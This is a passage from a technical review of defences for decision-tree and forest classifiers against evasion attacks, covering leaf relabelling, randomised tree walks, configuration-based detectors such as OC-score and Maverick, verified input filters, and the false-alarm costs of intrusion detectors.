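Relabelling leaves for other purposes can also be computationally hard. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy did it in 2010 to make trees discriminate less, and Velikova and Daniels in 2004 to make predictions monotone, so that, for example, raising a given feature never lowers the predicted price. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) has a goal almost opposite to robustness, which is that people who get an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan, should be able to reverse it with a feasible change. The method switches some leaves from −1 to +1 until enough people have such a change available, while adding as few errors as possible.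 This is NP-hard, so the method uses an approximation. Labelling every leaf +1 would trivially satisfy the requirement, just as a constant prediction is trivially robust.

### Tests on ten datasets

Vos and Verwer tested relabelling on ten public datasets with 195 to 6,497 samples and 4 to 60 features. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and used one ε per dataset, between 0.005 and 0.1. Single trees had a maximum depth of five. Ensembles had 100 trees, with the same depth limit for boosting and none for forests.

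All scores come from five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats until every fifth has been used for testing. The attacks were exact searches of the relabelled models, so weak or outdated attacks cannot have inflated the results.

Averaged over the ten datasets, the scores were:

| Model | Adversarial accuracy, before | Adversarial accuracy, after | Benign accuracy, before | Benign accuracy, after |
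|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Boosted trees | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| GROOT tree | 0.76 | 0.78 | not reported | not reported |
| GROOT forest | 0.74 | 0.80 | not reported | not reported |

A model that always predicts the majority class would average 0.64 accuracy here, and no attack can change its predictions. The ordinary models scored slightly below that under attack. Relabelling raised them well above it and made the ordinary forest about as robust as a GROOT forest without relabelling.

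The gain in adversarial accuracy varied a lot. On data about forged banknotes, a random forest went from 0.846 to 0.849. On voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, a single tree went from 0.513 to 0.759. The biggest gain was for boosted trees on Qsar, a dataset about whether chemicals biodegrade, which went from 0.078 to 0.663.

GROOT models also improved, although their training already accounts for the attacker. GROOT moves samples near each split into the worst arrangement, then grows the rest of the tree as though they had stayed there. Some leaves therefore get labels that suit this arrangement rather than the samples that can actually reach them, and deeper trees have more of these leaves. Relabelling recomputes which samples can reach each leaf, so it can correct these labels.

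GROOT's better splits still mattered after relabelling. On Qsar, the single tree scored 0.661 under attack with ordinary splits and 0.736 with GROOT's, while forests scored 0.663 and 0.781. No choice of labels on the training data closed this gap, so it is a practical measure of how much robustness a model can lose by keeping ordinary splits.

### Two kinds of pruning

In these tests, relabelling was a stronger defence than adversarial pruning, with higher adversarial accuracy in 28 of 30 comparisons. The other two were a tie and a narrow loss, and the narrow loss was for a random forest on the banknote data.

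The likely reason is that pruning often had almost nothing to delete. On Sonar, a dataset with 60 features, pruning did not change the adversarial accuracy of any of the three kinds of model. Two samples with 60 features are rarely within 0.10 of each other on every feature, so the training data probably contained no conflicting pairs. In that case, an unrestricted model could have made every training sample safe, but the ordinary learner put its splits too close to the samples, and its forest scored 0.389 on test data. Relabelling raised this to 0.582.

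Yang and colleagues reported better results for pruning, which consistently improved robustness in their own experiments. Pruning also works for models without leaves, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, but it can help only if ε is large enough for samples to conflict.

Cost-complexity pruning, a much older method with a different aim, merges leaves when the split between them improves the fit by less than a chosen amount α. This makes the tree smaller and often more accurate on new data. Relabelling can also shrink a tree, since neighbouring leaves with the same label can merge.

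Vos and Verwer compared relabelling with cost-complexity pruning on a diabetes dataset, using trees of unlimited depth and a range of values for the pruning parameter α and the relabelling parameter ε. Both methods were more accurate than the original tree, with and without attacks at ε = 0.01. In general, pruning gave better benign accuracy and relabelling gave better adversarial accuracy. This makes sense, because pruning tends to keep a split that separates many training samples, even if all of them are close enough to the threshold for an attacker to move them across.

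### When the tree stops telling classes apart

Relabelling reduced benign accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of dataset and ordinary model, left it unchanged in two and raised it in seven. The increases were small; for example, the accuracy of boosted trees on a breast-cancer dataset rose from 0.917 to 0.931. Vos and Verwer suggest that relabelling acted as regularisation there by removing small regions that only fitted noise.

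The average loss for random forests was about seven percentage points, but three datasets account for nearly all of it. On the other seven, forests lost about one point on average. These are the worst cases:

| Dataset and majority share | Model | Benign accuracy, before | Benign accuracy, after | Adversarial accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qsar, 0.66 | Single tree | 0.819 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
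| Qsar, 0.66 | Boosted trees | 0.872 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Qsar, 0.66 | Random forest | 0.868 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Parkinson's, 0.75 | Random forest | 0.913 | 0.759 | 0.749 |
| Wine, 0.63 | Boosted trees | 0.774 | 0.494 | 0.494 |
| Wine, 0.63 | Random forest | 0.786 | 0.498 | 0.482 |

On Qsar, benign accuracy fell to the majority class's share of the data, and attacks didn't reduce it further. This suggests that the relabelled models predicted the same class for almost every input. The boosted model's adversarial accuracy rose from 0.078 to 0.663, but always predicting the majority class would have done about as well.

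The Wine result is stranger, because the boosted model scored only 0.494, while always predicting the majority class should score about 0.63. Benign and adversarial accuracy were again equal, so the model probably gave nearly the same answer for every sample. To save time, Vos and Verwer attacked ensembles on only 100 Wine test samples, which may have had a different mix of classes from the full dataset. Relabelling may also have made the model predict the minority class in some of the five repetitions. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

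The conflict graph shows how a collapse happens. At ε = 0 each sample can reach only its own leaf, and relabelling gives every leaf the majority class of its samples, as an ordinary learner would. As ε grows, samples reach more leaves and the graph gains edges. Eventually the smallest cover may be the entire minority class, and then every leaf that a majority-class sample can reach gets the majority label.

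This would be dangerous in a detector. If 99% of the training records are benign, labelling every leaf "benign" gives an adversarial accuracy of 99% on them but catches no attacks. Relabelling might produce this tree because it maximises adversarial accuracy. After relabelling, an operator should check how many leaves of each class are left and compare the new benign accuracy with the majority class's share of the records. If the tree has collapsed to one class, the operator can relabel it for a smaller ε, weight the rarer class more heavily, or train new splits.

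### Ensembles and new data

Vos and Verwer relabel an ensemble one tree at a time. This is straightforward in a forest, but the leaves of boosted trees hold numbers instead of classes. Neither their paper nor Vos's dissertation states what number a relabelled leaf receives.

The optimality proof applies to each tree separately, but not to the trees' combined vote. An attacker has to fool most of the trees with the same input, so a sample can be safe in the vote even if it is unsafe in several individual trees. Relabelling does not account for this, so it may sacrifice the sample needlessly.

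That happens in a made-up forest of three trees, each with a single split on the same feature, at 0.41, 0.44 and 0.47 respectively. Each tree predicts 0 at or below its split and 1 above it. The training data are class-0 samples at 0.37 and 0.38 and a class-1 sample at 0.50, and ε is 0.05.

The forest predicts 1 when at least two trees do, which happens when the input is above 0.44. Attacks can raise the class-0 samples only to 0.43 and lower the class-1 sample only to 0.45, so all three samples are safe.

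In the tree that splits at 0.41, both class-0 samples can cross into the right leaf, where they conflict with the class-1 sample. The smallest cover is the class-1 sample, so relabelling sets both leaves to 0. The other two trees keep their labels. An attacker can now move the class-1 sample to 0.46, where the trees that split at 0.41 and 0.47 both predict 0 and outvote the third. Adversarial accuracy on the training data falls from 3/3 to 2/3, even though the labels chosen for each tree are the best for that tree.

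This did not show up in the averages from the real datasets, where mean adversarial accuracy rose for all 30 combinations of dataset and ensemble. So relabelling each tree seems to be a good rule of thumb for ensembles, but the operator has to verify the result by attacking the whole ensemble again.

Even for a single tree, the proof covers only the training samples. In Vos and Verwer's table, relabelling lowers the mean adversarial accuracy of a GROOT tree from 0.892 to 0.889 on Ionosphere, a dataset of radar signals, although they write that it never reduced this mean for single trees. The drop, about one of the 351 samples, is consistent with the theorem because the scores come from test data, where a labelling that is optimal for the training samples can be slightly worse than the one it replaced.

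## Randomising the path through a tree and rejecting unusual inputs

A defender can also change how the system uses the trees without changing any split or label. One way is to send each input down a tree many times, with occasional random wrong turns, and average the answers. Another is to reject inputs that take an unusual route through the ensemble.

### Random walks through a tree

Tree Test Time Simulation (*TTTS*; Cohen, Arbili and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single walk through a tree with many random ones. At each node, a walk usually follows the result of the test but sometimes takes the other branch. The score for a class is the share of walks that end in a leaf of that class.

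Flips are most likely when the feature is close to the threshold. Cohen-Inger, Rokach and colleagues (2025), in *FairTTTS*, who adapted the method, give its flip rule as

$$p_{\text{flip}} = \max\left(p_{\max} - \frac{|v-t|}{\sigma+\kappa},\ 0\right).$$

Here $v$ is the input's value for the tested feature, $t$ is the threshold, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that feature at the node, and $p_{\max}$ is the highest flip probability allowed. The constant $\kappa$ is presumably a tiny number that prevents division by zero. TTTS also includes other flip rules, such as a fixed probability at every node.

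Take the node "feature 1 ≤ 5" from the small tree, with made-up values of $\sigma = 4$ and $p_{\max} = 0.3$:

| Feature 1 | Distance from threshold, divided by σ | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3.8 | 0.30 | 0 |

An input with a value of 6 goes right in 95% of walks. If an attacker lowers the value to 5, the test sends the input left, but 30% of walks still go right. At 3.8 or below, every walk goes left.

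Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the score for the whole tree:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{\text{leaves } \ell \text{ of class } c}\ \prod_{n \text{ on the path to } \ell} q_n(x).$$

The factor $q_n(x)$ is $1 - p_{\text{flip}}$ if the path follows the test's result at node $n$, and $p_{\text{flip}}$ if it goes the other way. Suppose the first node of the small tree flips with probability 0.1. The score for class −1 is then 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 for the original input (6, 8) and 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 for the altered input (5, 8). The ordinary tree would give scores of 1 and 0. The altered input is still misclassified, but by a smaller margin.

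### What the AUC figures mean

Cohen and his co-authors tested TTTS on 50 datasets and scored it by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones and is 0.5 for random guessing.

| | Ordinary tree | TTTS |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.714 | 0.773 |
| White-box attack | 0.337 | 0.680 |
| Black-box attack | 0.628 | 0.719 |

They also report that TTTS was much more effective than Feature Squeezing, a defence that coarsens the inputs, and that it gave forests similar robustness.

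The gain without an attack probably comes from averaging. A deep tree often gives every input a score of 0 or 1, which leaves many ties, and random walks break them by mixing in the scores of neighbouring leaves. A forest already averages many trees, so it has less to gain from more averaging.

A higher AUC under attack need not mean that more inputs get the right label. The altered input above scores 0.27 for its true class, while a typical input of the other class might score near 0.1 for that same class. The altered input ranks above those inputs, which raises the AUC, but an operator who picks the class with the higher score still mislabels it. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 would label it correctly but mislabel every unaltered input of the other class at (5, 8), since no method that looks only at the input after alteration can tell the two apart.

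The white-box result also depends on whether the attacker searched the randomised model or the original tree, which Cohen and colleagues do not specify in their abstract. If it was the original tree, an attack that makes the smallest possible change would stop just past a threshold, where walks flip most often, so the test would have been unusually easy for TTTS. In the example, an attacker who knows about the flips can remove them at that node by lowering feature 1 by 2.2 instead of 1. Until someone runs an adaptive attack, 0.680 is best read as an upper limit on how well TTTS would do against one.

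The randomness itself gives little protection against a white-box attacker, who can calculate the expected score from the formula without simulating walks. It may help the attacker, because the score now changes gradually near a threshold instead of staying flat, which would give gradient methods that fail on ordinary trees a slope to follow. Evasion is harder for a black-box attacker, since the same query can get different answers. With 100 walks, a score near 0.5 varies by about 0.05 from one query to the next, though the attacker can reduce this variation by repeating the query and averaging the scores.

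Cohen-Inger and colleagues use the same idea in FairTTTS to reduce discrimination. When a node tests a protected attribute, such as sex, and sends someone from a disadvantaged group towards the unfavourable class, FairTTTS multiplies the flip probability by a factor above 1, capping the result at 0.5. On seven datasets, their fairness measures improved by an average of 21% and accuracy rose by 0.55%. This suggests that a few flipped decisions need not reduce benign accuracy, but the method is modified, the experiments involved no attacker, and the team includes two of the researchers behind TTTS.

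Their own flip rule needs correcting because it can produce a negative probability. The rule divides the distance from the threshold by the largest such distance in the tree and subtracts the result from $p_{\max}$. With their example value of $p_{\max} = 0.1$, the probability becomes negative as soon as the distance exceeds a tenth of the maximum, although they say it stays at or above zero. The original TTTS rule avoids this by cutting off at zero.

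### Scoring an unfamiliar route

Devos and colleagues suspected that evasion attacks tend to land in empty output configurations, which no training example reaches. Their detector, OC-score, measures how far an input's configuration is from the nearest one that a training example reaches.

The defender first runs the training data through the ensemble and keeps the output configurations of the examples it classifies correctly, separated by class. These are the reference sets. For a new input $x$ with predicted class $\hat y$,

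$$\text{OC-score}(x) = \min_{o' \in R_{\hat y}} h(\text{OC}(x), o').$$

$R_{\hat y}$ is the reference set for the predicted class, and $h$ is the Hamming distance, the number of trees in which two configurations have different leaves. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the model gives no answer.

Here is a made-up forest of five trees, with numbered leaves. The benign reference set has three configurations:

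- (1, 2, 1, 3, 2)
- (1, 2, 4, 3, 1)
- (2, 2, 1, 3, 2)

A new benign input reaches (1, 2, 1, 3, 1). It differs from the first reference only in the last tree, so its score is 1.

An attack record reaches leaves (4, 1, 3, 2, 3), and all five trees vote "malicious". The attacker alters it just enough to reach benign leaves in three trees, giving (1, 2, 3, 3, 3). The forest now predicts "benign" by three votes to two. But no benign reference reaches leaf 3 in the third or fifth tree, so the score is 2. A detector that flags scores above 1 accepts the first input and rejects the second.

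The comparison uses only the predicted class because the altered record's similarity to attack records should not make a "benign" verdict look more trustworthy. The altered record still shares two leaves with its original and may also be close to other attack records.

### What the theorem proves

Devos and colleagues prove that inputs with unusual configurations have higher scores on average, given two assumptions. The first is that no two splits in the ensemble are identical, so crossing one threshold changes the leaf in at most one tree. This assumption may fail in a forest because the trees' thresholds come from much the same data.

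The second assumption is about rarity. Call a configuration unlikely if a normal input has less than some small probability of landing in its box. An unlikely configuration is unusual if its surroundings are sparse as well: for any distance $w$, the configurations within $w$ of it are no more likely to contain a reference example than those within $w$ of a configuration that is not unlikely. The second assumption is that adversarial examples use unusual configurations. Under these conditions,

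$$\mathbb{E}[\text{OC-score} \mid \text{likely configuration}] < \mathbb{E}[\text{OC-score} \mid \text{unlikely configuration}].$$

The theorem's result depends mostly on its second assumption, that attacks land where there are few references nearby. The nearest reference is then naturally farther away. The theorem also treats inputs as random draws from normal data that happen to fall in unlikely configurations, whereas an attacker chooses where to land. Read literally, the theorem implies false alarms on unusual benign inputs as much as it guarantees that the detector catches attacks.

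### Tests on eight datasets

The experiments are better evidence. Devos and colleagues trained boosted trees, random forests and GROOT forests on each of eight datasets with 8 to 784 features. In each fold of five-fold cross-validation, they mixed 2,000 unaltered test examples with 2,000 adversarial ones, 500 from each of four attacks. OC-score's average AUC for distinguishing the two ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 for boosted trees, from 0.91 to 1.00 for random forests, and from 0.85 to 0.99 for GROOT forests.

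They compared it with four other detectors. The simplest is ambiguity, $1 - |2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the ensemble's probability for the positive class; it is highest at $p = 0.5$. Local outlier factor and isolation forest flag inputs far from the training data, without using the ensemble. ML-LOO, which comes from work on neural networks, sets each feature to zero in turn and measures how much the resulting change in the prediction varies across features.

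Two of the attacks look for the smallest successful change, so they usually leave the ensemble barely convinced of the wrong class. The other two tend to produce confident mistakes. Average AUCs were:

| Detector | Boosted trees, low / high confidence | Random forest, low / high confidence | GROOT, low / high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Ambiguity | 0.98 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.70 |
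| Local outlier factor | 0.52 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.90 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.77 |
| ML-LOO | 0.80 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.43 |

Ambiguity detects low-confidence attacks better than OC-score and takes almost no computation, but an attacker can defeat it by changing the input more. In an earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) allowed changes up to five times the median smallest change. On a speech dataset, the average ambiguity of attacked inputs fell from 0.68 to 0.008, below the 0.017 of normal inputs, so the detector ranked normal inputs as more suspicious than the attacks. OC-score stayed stable.

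Computing an OC-score took less than 0.2 milliseconds on six of the eight datasets. If no tree has more than 256 leaves, each leaf number fits in one byte, and an ordinary processor can compare the input with 32 references at once. The time grows with the number of trees and references, but the detector does not seem to need every reference. On the largest dataset, which had 581,000 examples, keeping a tenth of the references cut the time by 97% and barely affected detection.

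Choosing the threshold is harder, as Devos, Meert and Davis acknowledge. AUC measures how well a score ranks inputs, but an operator has to pick one cut-off and accept that benign inputs scoring above it will be rejected. Removing references raises some scores and never lowers any, so a threshold chosen with the full reference set may reject too many inputs with a smaller one.

### Looking for a familiar configuration

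All four attacks in these tests searched the ensemble and ignored the detector. An adaptive attacker would look for a misclassified input that takes a familiar route through the trees. In the five-tree example, this means also changing the leaves the input reaches in the third and fifth trees, to get (1, 2, 1, 3, 2), which has a score of 0.

Devos and colleagues did not test such an attack, but the tools for it exist. Suppose the detector accepts scores up to $k$ and the ensemble has $M$ trees. Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed-integer program already has a variable for each leaf that is 1 if the altered input reaches it. For a reference configuration $o'$ of the class the attacker wants, one more constraint is enough:

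$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} l_{m,\,o'_m} \ge M - k.$$

It requires the altered input to share at least $M - k$ leaves with the reference. Solving the program for each reference and keeping the smallest change gives the exact answer. With $k = 0$ no solver is needed, because each reference configuration is a box, and the distance to a box is the same simple calculation as for a single leaf.

The same reasoning limits what OC-score can achieve. An attacker who can turn an input into an exact copy of a correctly classified training example of the other class gets a score of 0, so the detector cannot raise the smallest evading change above the distance to the nearest such example. How much it raises the smallest evading change within that limit is an open question. The increase could be large, since an ordinary attack only has to reach a nearby empty configuration.

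The closest thing to a test of an attacker who tries to match a normal example's leaves is the attack that maximises the ensemble's confidence in the wrong class. It moves more trees to leaves of that class, which should make the configuration look more normal, and OC-score still did well against these high-confidence attacks. But this is weak evidence, because an attack can combine leaves reached by different examples without matching any one of them.

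OC-score can also miss disguised floods, because the configuration records which leaves an input reaches, not how far out it lies inside them. If a benign minute of traffic reaches leaves with no upper limit on outgoing packets, an attacker can multiply that count by a thousand, stay in the same leaves, and keep a score of 0. An upper-limit patch, which is itself a kind of rejection, would catch this flood. AdIoTack's search picks leaves tree by tree, so some of its disguises might have unusual configurations, but nobody has tried OC-score on them.

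### Intrusion detection

Iceman, the system for network intrusion detection that flags inputs near known evasion regions, did better than OC-score in Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's four case studies. Each figure is the share of altered and unaltered records handled correctly:

| Data | GROOT | OC-score | Iceman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service traffic | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| IoT traffic | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
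| Hyundai vehicle network | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Ford vehicle network | 0.74 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

OC-score's two failures suggest that its results may not carry over to every dataset. The failures may be due to the small size of the attacks, which changed features by between 0.0001 and 0.005 of their range. Such a change may cross only one or two split thresholds, and the resulting configuration can still be close to a reference. A poorly chosen rejection threshold probably isn't the cause, because the researchers tuned it for each dataset.

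The comparison favours Iceman, however, because the researchers used VoTE, a verification program for tree ensembles, both to find the evasion regions in advance and, together with another tool, to generate the attacks. Iceman was therefore tested on the kind of attack it had been prepared for. OC-score needs no assumption about how far the attacker can change an input.

Iceman also merges the intervals from all evasion regions separately for each feature, rather than storing each region as a whole box. If one region is 0 to 1 on both features and another is 5 to 6 on both, the input (0.5, 5.5) is in neither, yet both of its values fall inside a stored interval. This could cause false alarms in data with many regions. The printed scoring formula also conflicts with the text. The formula adds up the importance of the features that fall inside the intervals, so a high total means a close match,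 but in the text the score is a distance and low values are flagged. Anyone rebuilding the system should check the released code.

OC-score was too slow for use in a moving car. Vehicle components exchange messages over a shared network, and at high speed a new message can arrive every 112 microseconds. In *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani measured OC-score on two vehicle datasets with ensembles of 254 trees. It took an average of 6,299 microseconds per message on one and 31,539 on the other. Even cutting these times by 97% with a smaller reference set would leave both above 112 microseconds.

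Their 2025 system, Maverick, replaces the search with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. They train it on the reference configurations, so it should reproduce familiar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly, and the size of its error is the evasion score. Maverick took 74 and 56 microseconds, and its detection accuracy was 1.000 and 0.999, within a thousandth of OC-score's. Faster approximate searches of the reference set had produced too many false positives.

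Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani describe the two methods as mathematically equivalent, which is true of less than it sounds. Their error measure for two configurations $u$ and $v$, with $n$ trees, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(|u_i - v_i|,\, 1)\right)^2} = \frac{h(u,v)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The leaf numbers are integers, so each tree contributes 0 or 1, and the result is the Hamming distance divided by a constant. But this compares an input with its nearest reference, while Maverick compares it with the autoencoder's output. The two detectors agreed closely in experiments, but they may not do so elsewhere.

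In these tests, the attacker trained a substitute model on separate data and attacked that model, without trying to fool the autoencoder. The researchers also warn that someone could poison the reference set, which would change what counts as normal. Poisoning would harm OC-score in the same way, because one planted example that the ensemble classifies as the attacker wants would make every input in its box count as normal.

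### Filters from verified ranges

OC-score and Maverick estimate whether an input is suspicious. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2019) instead finds every region where an ensemble breaks a stated rule, and filters out inputs from those regions before they reach the model.

They translate the trees and the rule into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, which either finds an input that breaks the rule or proves that there is none. The method then works outwards:

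1. Start a box at the rule-breaking input.
2. Search a thin slab next to the box, in each direction along each feature. If the slab contains another rule-breaking input, add it to the box.
3. Stop when no slab in any direction contains one.
4. Cut the box along the edges of slabs that turned out to be clean, and discard outer pieces that the solver proves clean.
5. Exclude the whole region from the search and look for a rule-breaking input elsewhere. Finish when the solver proves that none remains.

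The finished filter provably covers every violation within the range of values that the operator specifies, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing by searching that range for one it missed. In the case study, this was the range of the training data, so an operator would also have to reject any input outside it.

The case study used 100 boosted trees, each at most three tests deep, to predict house prices from seven features. One rule was that a house with a living area of at least 7,000 must cost at least 500,000 dollars. Finding and trimming the region that violated this rule took 822 solver calls and about 18 minutes, and trimming removed 26% of the region's volume. Two regions also violated the rule that every house must cost more than 50,000 dollars. The solver proved in under two seconds that no predicted price reached 10 million dollars.

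The method slows down quickly as trees get deeper. The living-area rule took nearly five hours at a depth of four and about 70 hours at five. Sato and colleagues conclude that the method is practical for fewer than about 200 trees with a depth below five. The IoT forests in AdIoTack's experiments were deeper, at 8 to 20. Coarser settings, such as thicker slabs and fewer attempts at trimming, save time but reject more. For one rule and 180 trees, coarser settings cut the running time from 23.5 hours to 7.6 but almost tripled the filter's volume. The researchers report only volumes, so it is unclear how many real houses the filter would reject.

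For rules like these, a much simpler defence is to run the model and check whether its answer breaks the rule. This catches every violation, rejects nothing else, and needs no solver. Sato and colleagues consider such a check but prefer the filter because it acts before the model runs. However, running a tree ensemble takes little compute. The stronger argument for their method is that developers learn where the model fails before anyone uses it.

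An output check cannot enforce robustness in the same way, because the system has no access to an input's true class. Iceman avoids this problem by searching for evasion regions around labelled examples, so it closely resembles the input filter.

### After a rejection

TTTS always gives an answer. The other methods differ in what they do with a suspicious input:

| Method | What happens to a suspicious input |
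|---|---|
| Upper-limit patch | The tree votes "malicious" |
| OC-score | The model gives no answer |
| Iceman | The alert gets a new label and priority |
| Maverick | The evasion score goes to the manufacturer's security centre with the event |
| Input filter | Separate software handles the input, and may refuse it |

Iceman uses the detector to correct the original classification. If a record was classified as benign but flagged as altered, Iceman treats it as a likely missed attack and gives it top priority. If a flagged record was classified as an attack, Iceman treats it as a likely false alarm and gives it lower priority. The second rule makes sense if somebody is disguising harmless traffic as attacks to exhaust the analysts. In two of the case studies, Iceman removed 7,552 and 10,800 false alarms, even though the unprotected detectors had made none on unaltered traffic.

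It also gives an attacker a new way to disguise a real attack that the forest recognises, which would normally get top priority. If the attacker can alter the attack so that it still looks like one but also resembles a doctored benign record, Iceman would mark it as a likely false alarm. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani do not test this.

When OC-score rejects an input, the operator of a network monitor must still decide what to do with the traffic. If the monitor lets rejected traffic through, rejection is as useful to an attacker as a "benign" verdict. If it blocks that traffic, the attacker may be able to cut off a device by making its normal traffic look odd. Sending rejected inputs to a person avoids both problems if there are few enough to read. That is realistic for loan applications but much less so for a network that produces thousands of records a minute.

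## What patches cost on benign traffic

Almost every input to a deployed detector is benign, so a patch that stops most attacks can still be unusable if it mishandles one benign input in a hundred. The patched system can give a benign input the wrong class, flag it as an attack, or give no answer. These errors create different work for the operator, and a single accuracy figure may not show which ones a patch causes.

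### Three costs behind one accuracy figure

Here is how three made-up patches for a device classifier might handle 1,000 benign minutes of traffic:

| | Right device | Wrong device | Flagged as attack | No answer | Accuracy, all inputs | Accuracy, answered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 980 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| Patch B | 980 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| Patch C | 980 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 98% | 100% |

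With patch A, the operator may apply the wrong security policy to a device and never notice. Patch B produces 20 false alarms that somebody has to read. Patch C looks perfect if a study counts only the inputs the patched tree classifies, because a patch can then score better by leaving difficult inputs unclassified.

Upper limits mainly cause false alarms, while OC-score gives no answer for some inputs. Relabelling and the random walks of TTTS change the class assigned to some inputs. If a detector has only two classes, benign and malicious, a misclassified benign input is a false alarm.

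### How often benign traffic exceeds a maximum

An upper limit doesn't reduce benign accuracy until a benign input exceeds it. A simple bound on how often this happens holds for any distribution of traffic, as long as the readings are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines random values as exchangeable if their joint distribution is the same in every order. Independent draws from one fixed source meet this condition, but readings that drift upwards don't, because the later ones tend to be larger.

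Suppose an operator has $n$ past readings of one feature and sets the limit at the largest. Together with the next reading there are $n+1$, and at most one of them can be larger than all the others. Under exchangeability it is equally likely to be in any position, so

$$P\big(x_{n+1} > \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)\big) \le \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The chance is lower if readings can tie for the largest. With limits on $k$ features, the chance of exceeding at least one is at most $k/(n+1)$, the sum of the separate chances, however the features are correlated.

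Fourteen days of one-minute records give $n = 14 \times 1{,}440 = 20{,}160$. With limits on ten features, the chance that a new minute exceeds at least one limit is at most 10/20,161, or about 0.05%. That is an average of at most about 0.7 such minutes per device per day.

This is an average over possible training periods, but an operator has only one. For a single feature without ties, about one training period in twenty has a maximum so low that new minutes exceed it at more than three times the average rate.

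Pashamokhtari and colleagues did not report how the additional patch on outgoing packets affects benign traffic, but the same bound gives an estimate. Their training data contain about 74,000 minutes per device on average. With one limited feature and one maximum per device, the bound is about one excess per device every 52 days, or about four in their whole test set of 285,969 minutes if each device had a similar share of the training and test data.

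Separate limits for each leaf could affect far more benign traffic. If a tree with $L$ leaves was grown on other data, at most one of the $n+1$ minutes in each leaf can have the largest value of a given feature, so at most $L$ minutes hold such a record across the tree. The bound becomes $kL/(n+1)$. With 200 leaves, ten features and two weeks of data, it is about 10% instead of 0.05%. This bounds the chance of changing one tree's vote, and the true figure may be much lower, but the bound grows with the number of leaves because they divide the training data among them.

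### From an excess to an alarm

An excess need not raise an alarm in a forest, because it may change too few trees' votes. Using the average scores and thresholds from the IoT forest, and assuming 100 trees, the numbers are:

| Device | Average votes | Alarm below | Votes that must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiFX bulb | 72 | 57 | 16 |
| Amazon Echo | 94 | 84 | 11 |
| Belkin motion sensor | 96 | 90 | 7 |
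| Hue bulb | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| Samsung camera | 100 | 99.8 | 1 |

The forest identifies the Samsung camera most confidently, so the camera tolerates the fewest changed votes, and a single one is enough to raise an alarm.

When an additional patch sets one maximum per device, any excess over it removes all the device's votes. For ten features limited this way, the rate of 0.7 excesses a day is also a bound on the rate of extra alarms.

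### Why most alarms are false

The IoT forest's reported false-positive rate of 0.09% gives 1,440 × 0.0009 ≈ 1.3 false alarms per device per day, which may be manageable for a household. An internet provider that monitors a million devices would have 1.3 million a day. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, uses a figure of 12 alerts an hour for one analyst. At 12 alerts an hour each, the provider would need 4,500 analysts on duty around the clock. At a false-positive rate of 9%, the other rate reported for this forest, it would need 450,000.

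The rarity of attacks makes this worse. Let $b$ be the share of minutes that contain an attack, $d$ the share of attack minutes detected and $f$ the false-positive rate. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}.$$

Suppose a device takes part in an attack for ten minutes in a year of 525,600 minutes:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share real |
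|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0.09% | 9.2 | 473 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 0.09% | 10 | 473 | 2.1% |
| 92% | 0.045% | 9.2 | 237 | 3.7% |
| 92% | 0.14% | 9.2 | 736 | 1.2% |
| 92% | 9% | 9.2 | 47,303 | 0.02% |

Perfect detection barely changes the share of alarms that are real, while halving the false-positive rate nearly doubles it. The 0.14% row is the original false-positive rate of 0.09% plus the 0.05 percentage points from the ten-feature bound. The extra false alarms are a serious problem when the original rate is 0.09%, but would hardly be noticeable if it were 9%.

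Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a similar case, a small computer installation with a million audit records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even with perfect detection, only about 2% of alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For two thirds of alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.001%. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

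Erbacher objects to accuracy as a measure of such detectors, because correct decisions on benign traffic vastly outnumber those on attacks. He also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities. Some divide false alarms by benign inputs, and others by all alarms. In the first row of the table above, the first definition gives 0.09% and the second gives 98%.

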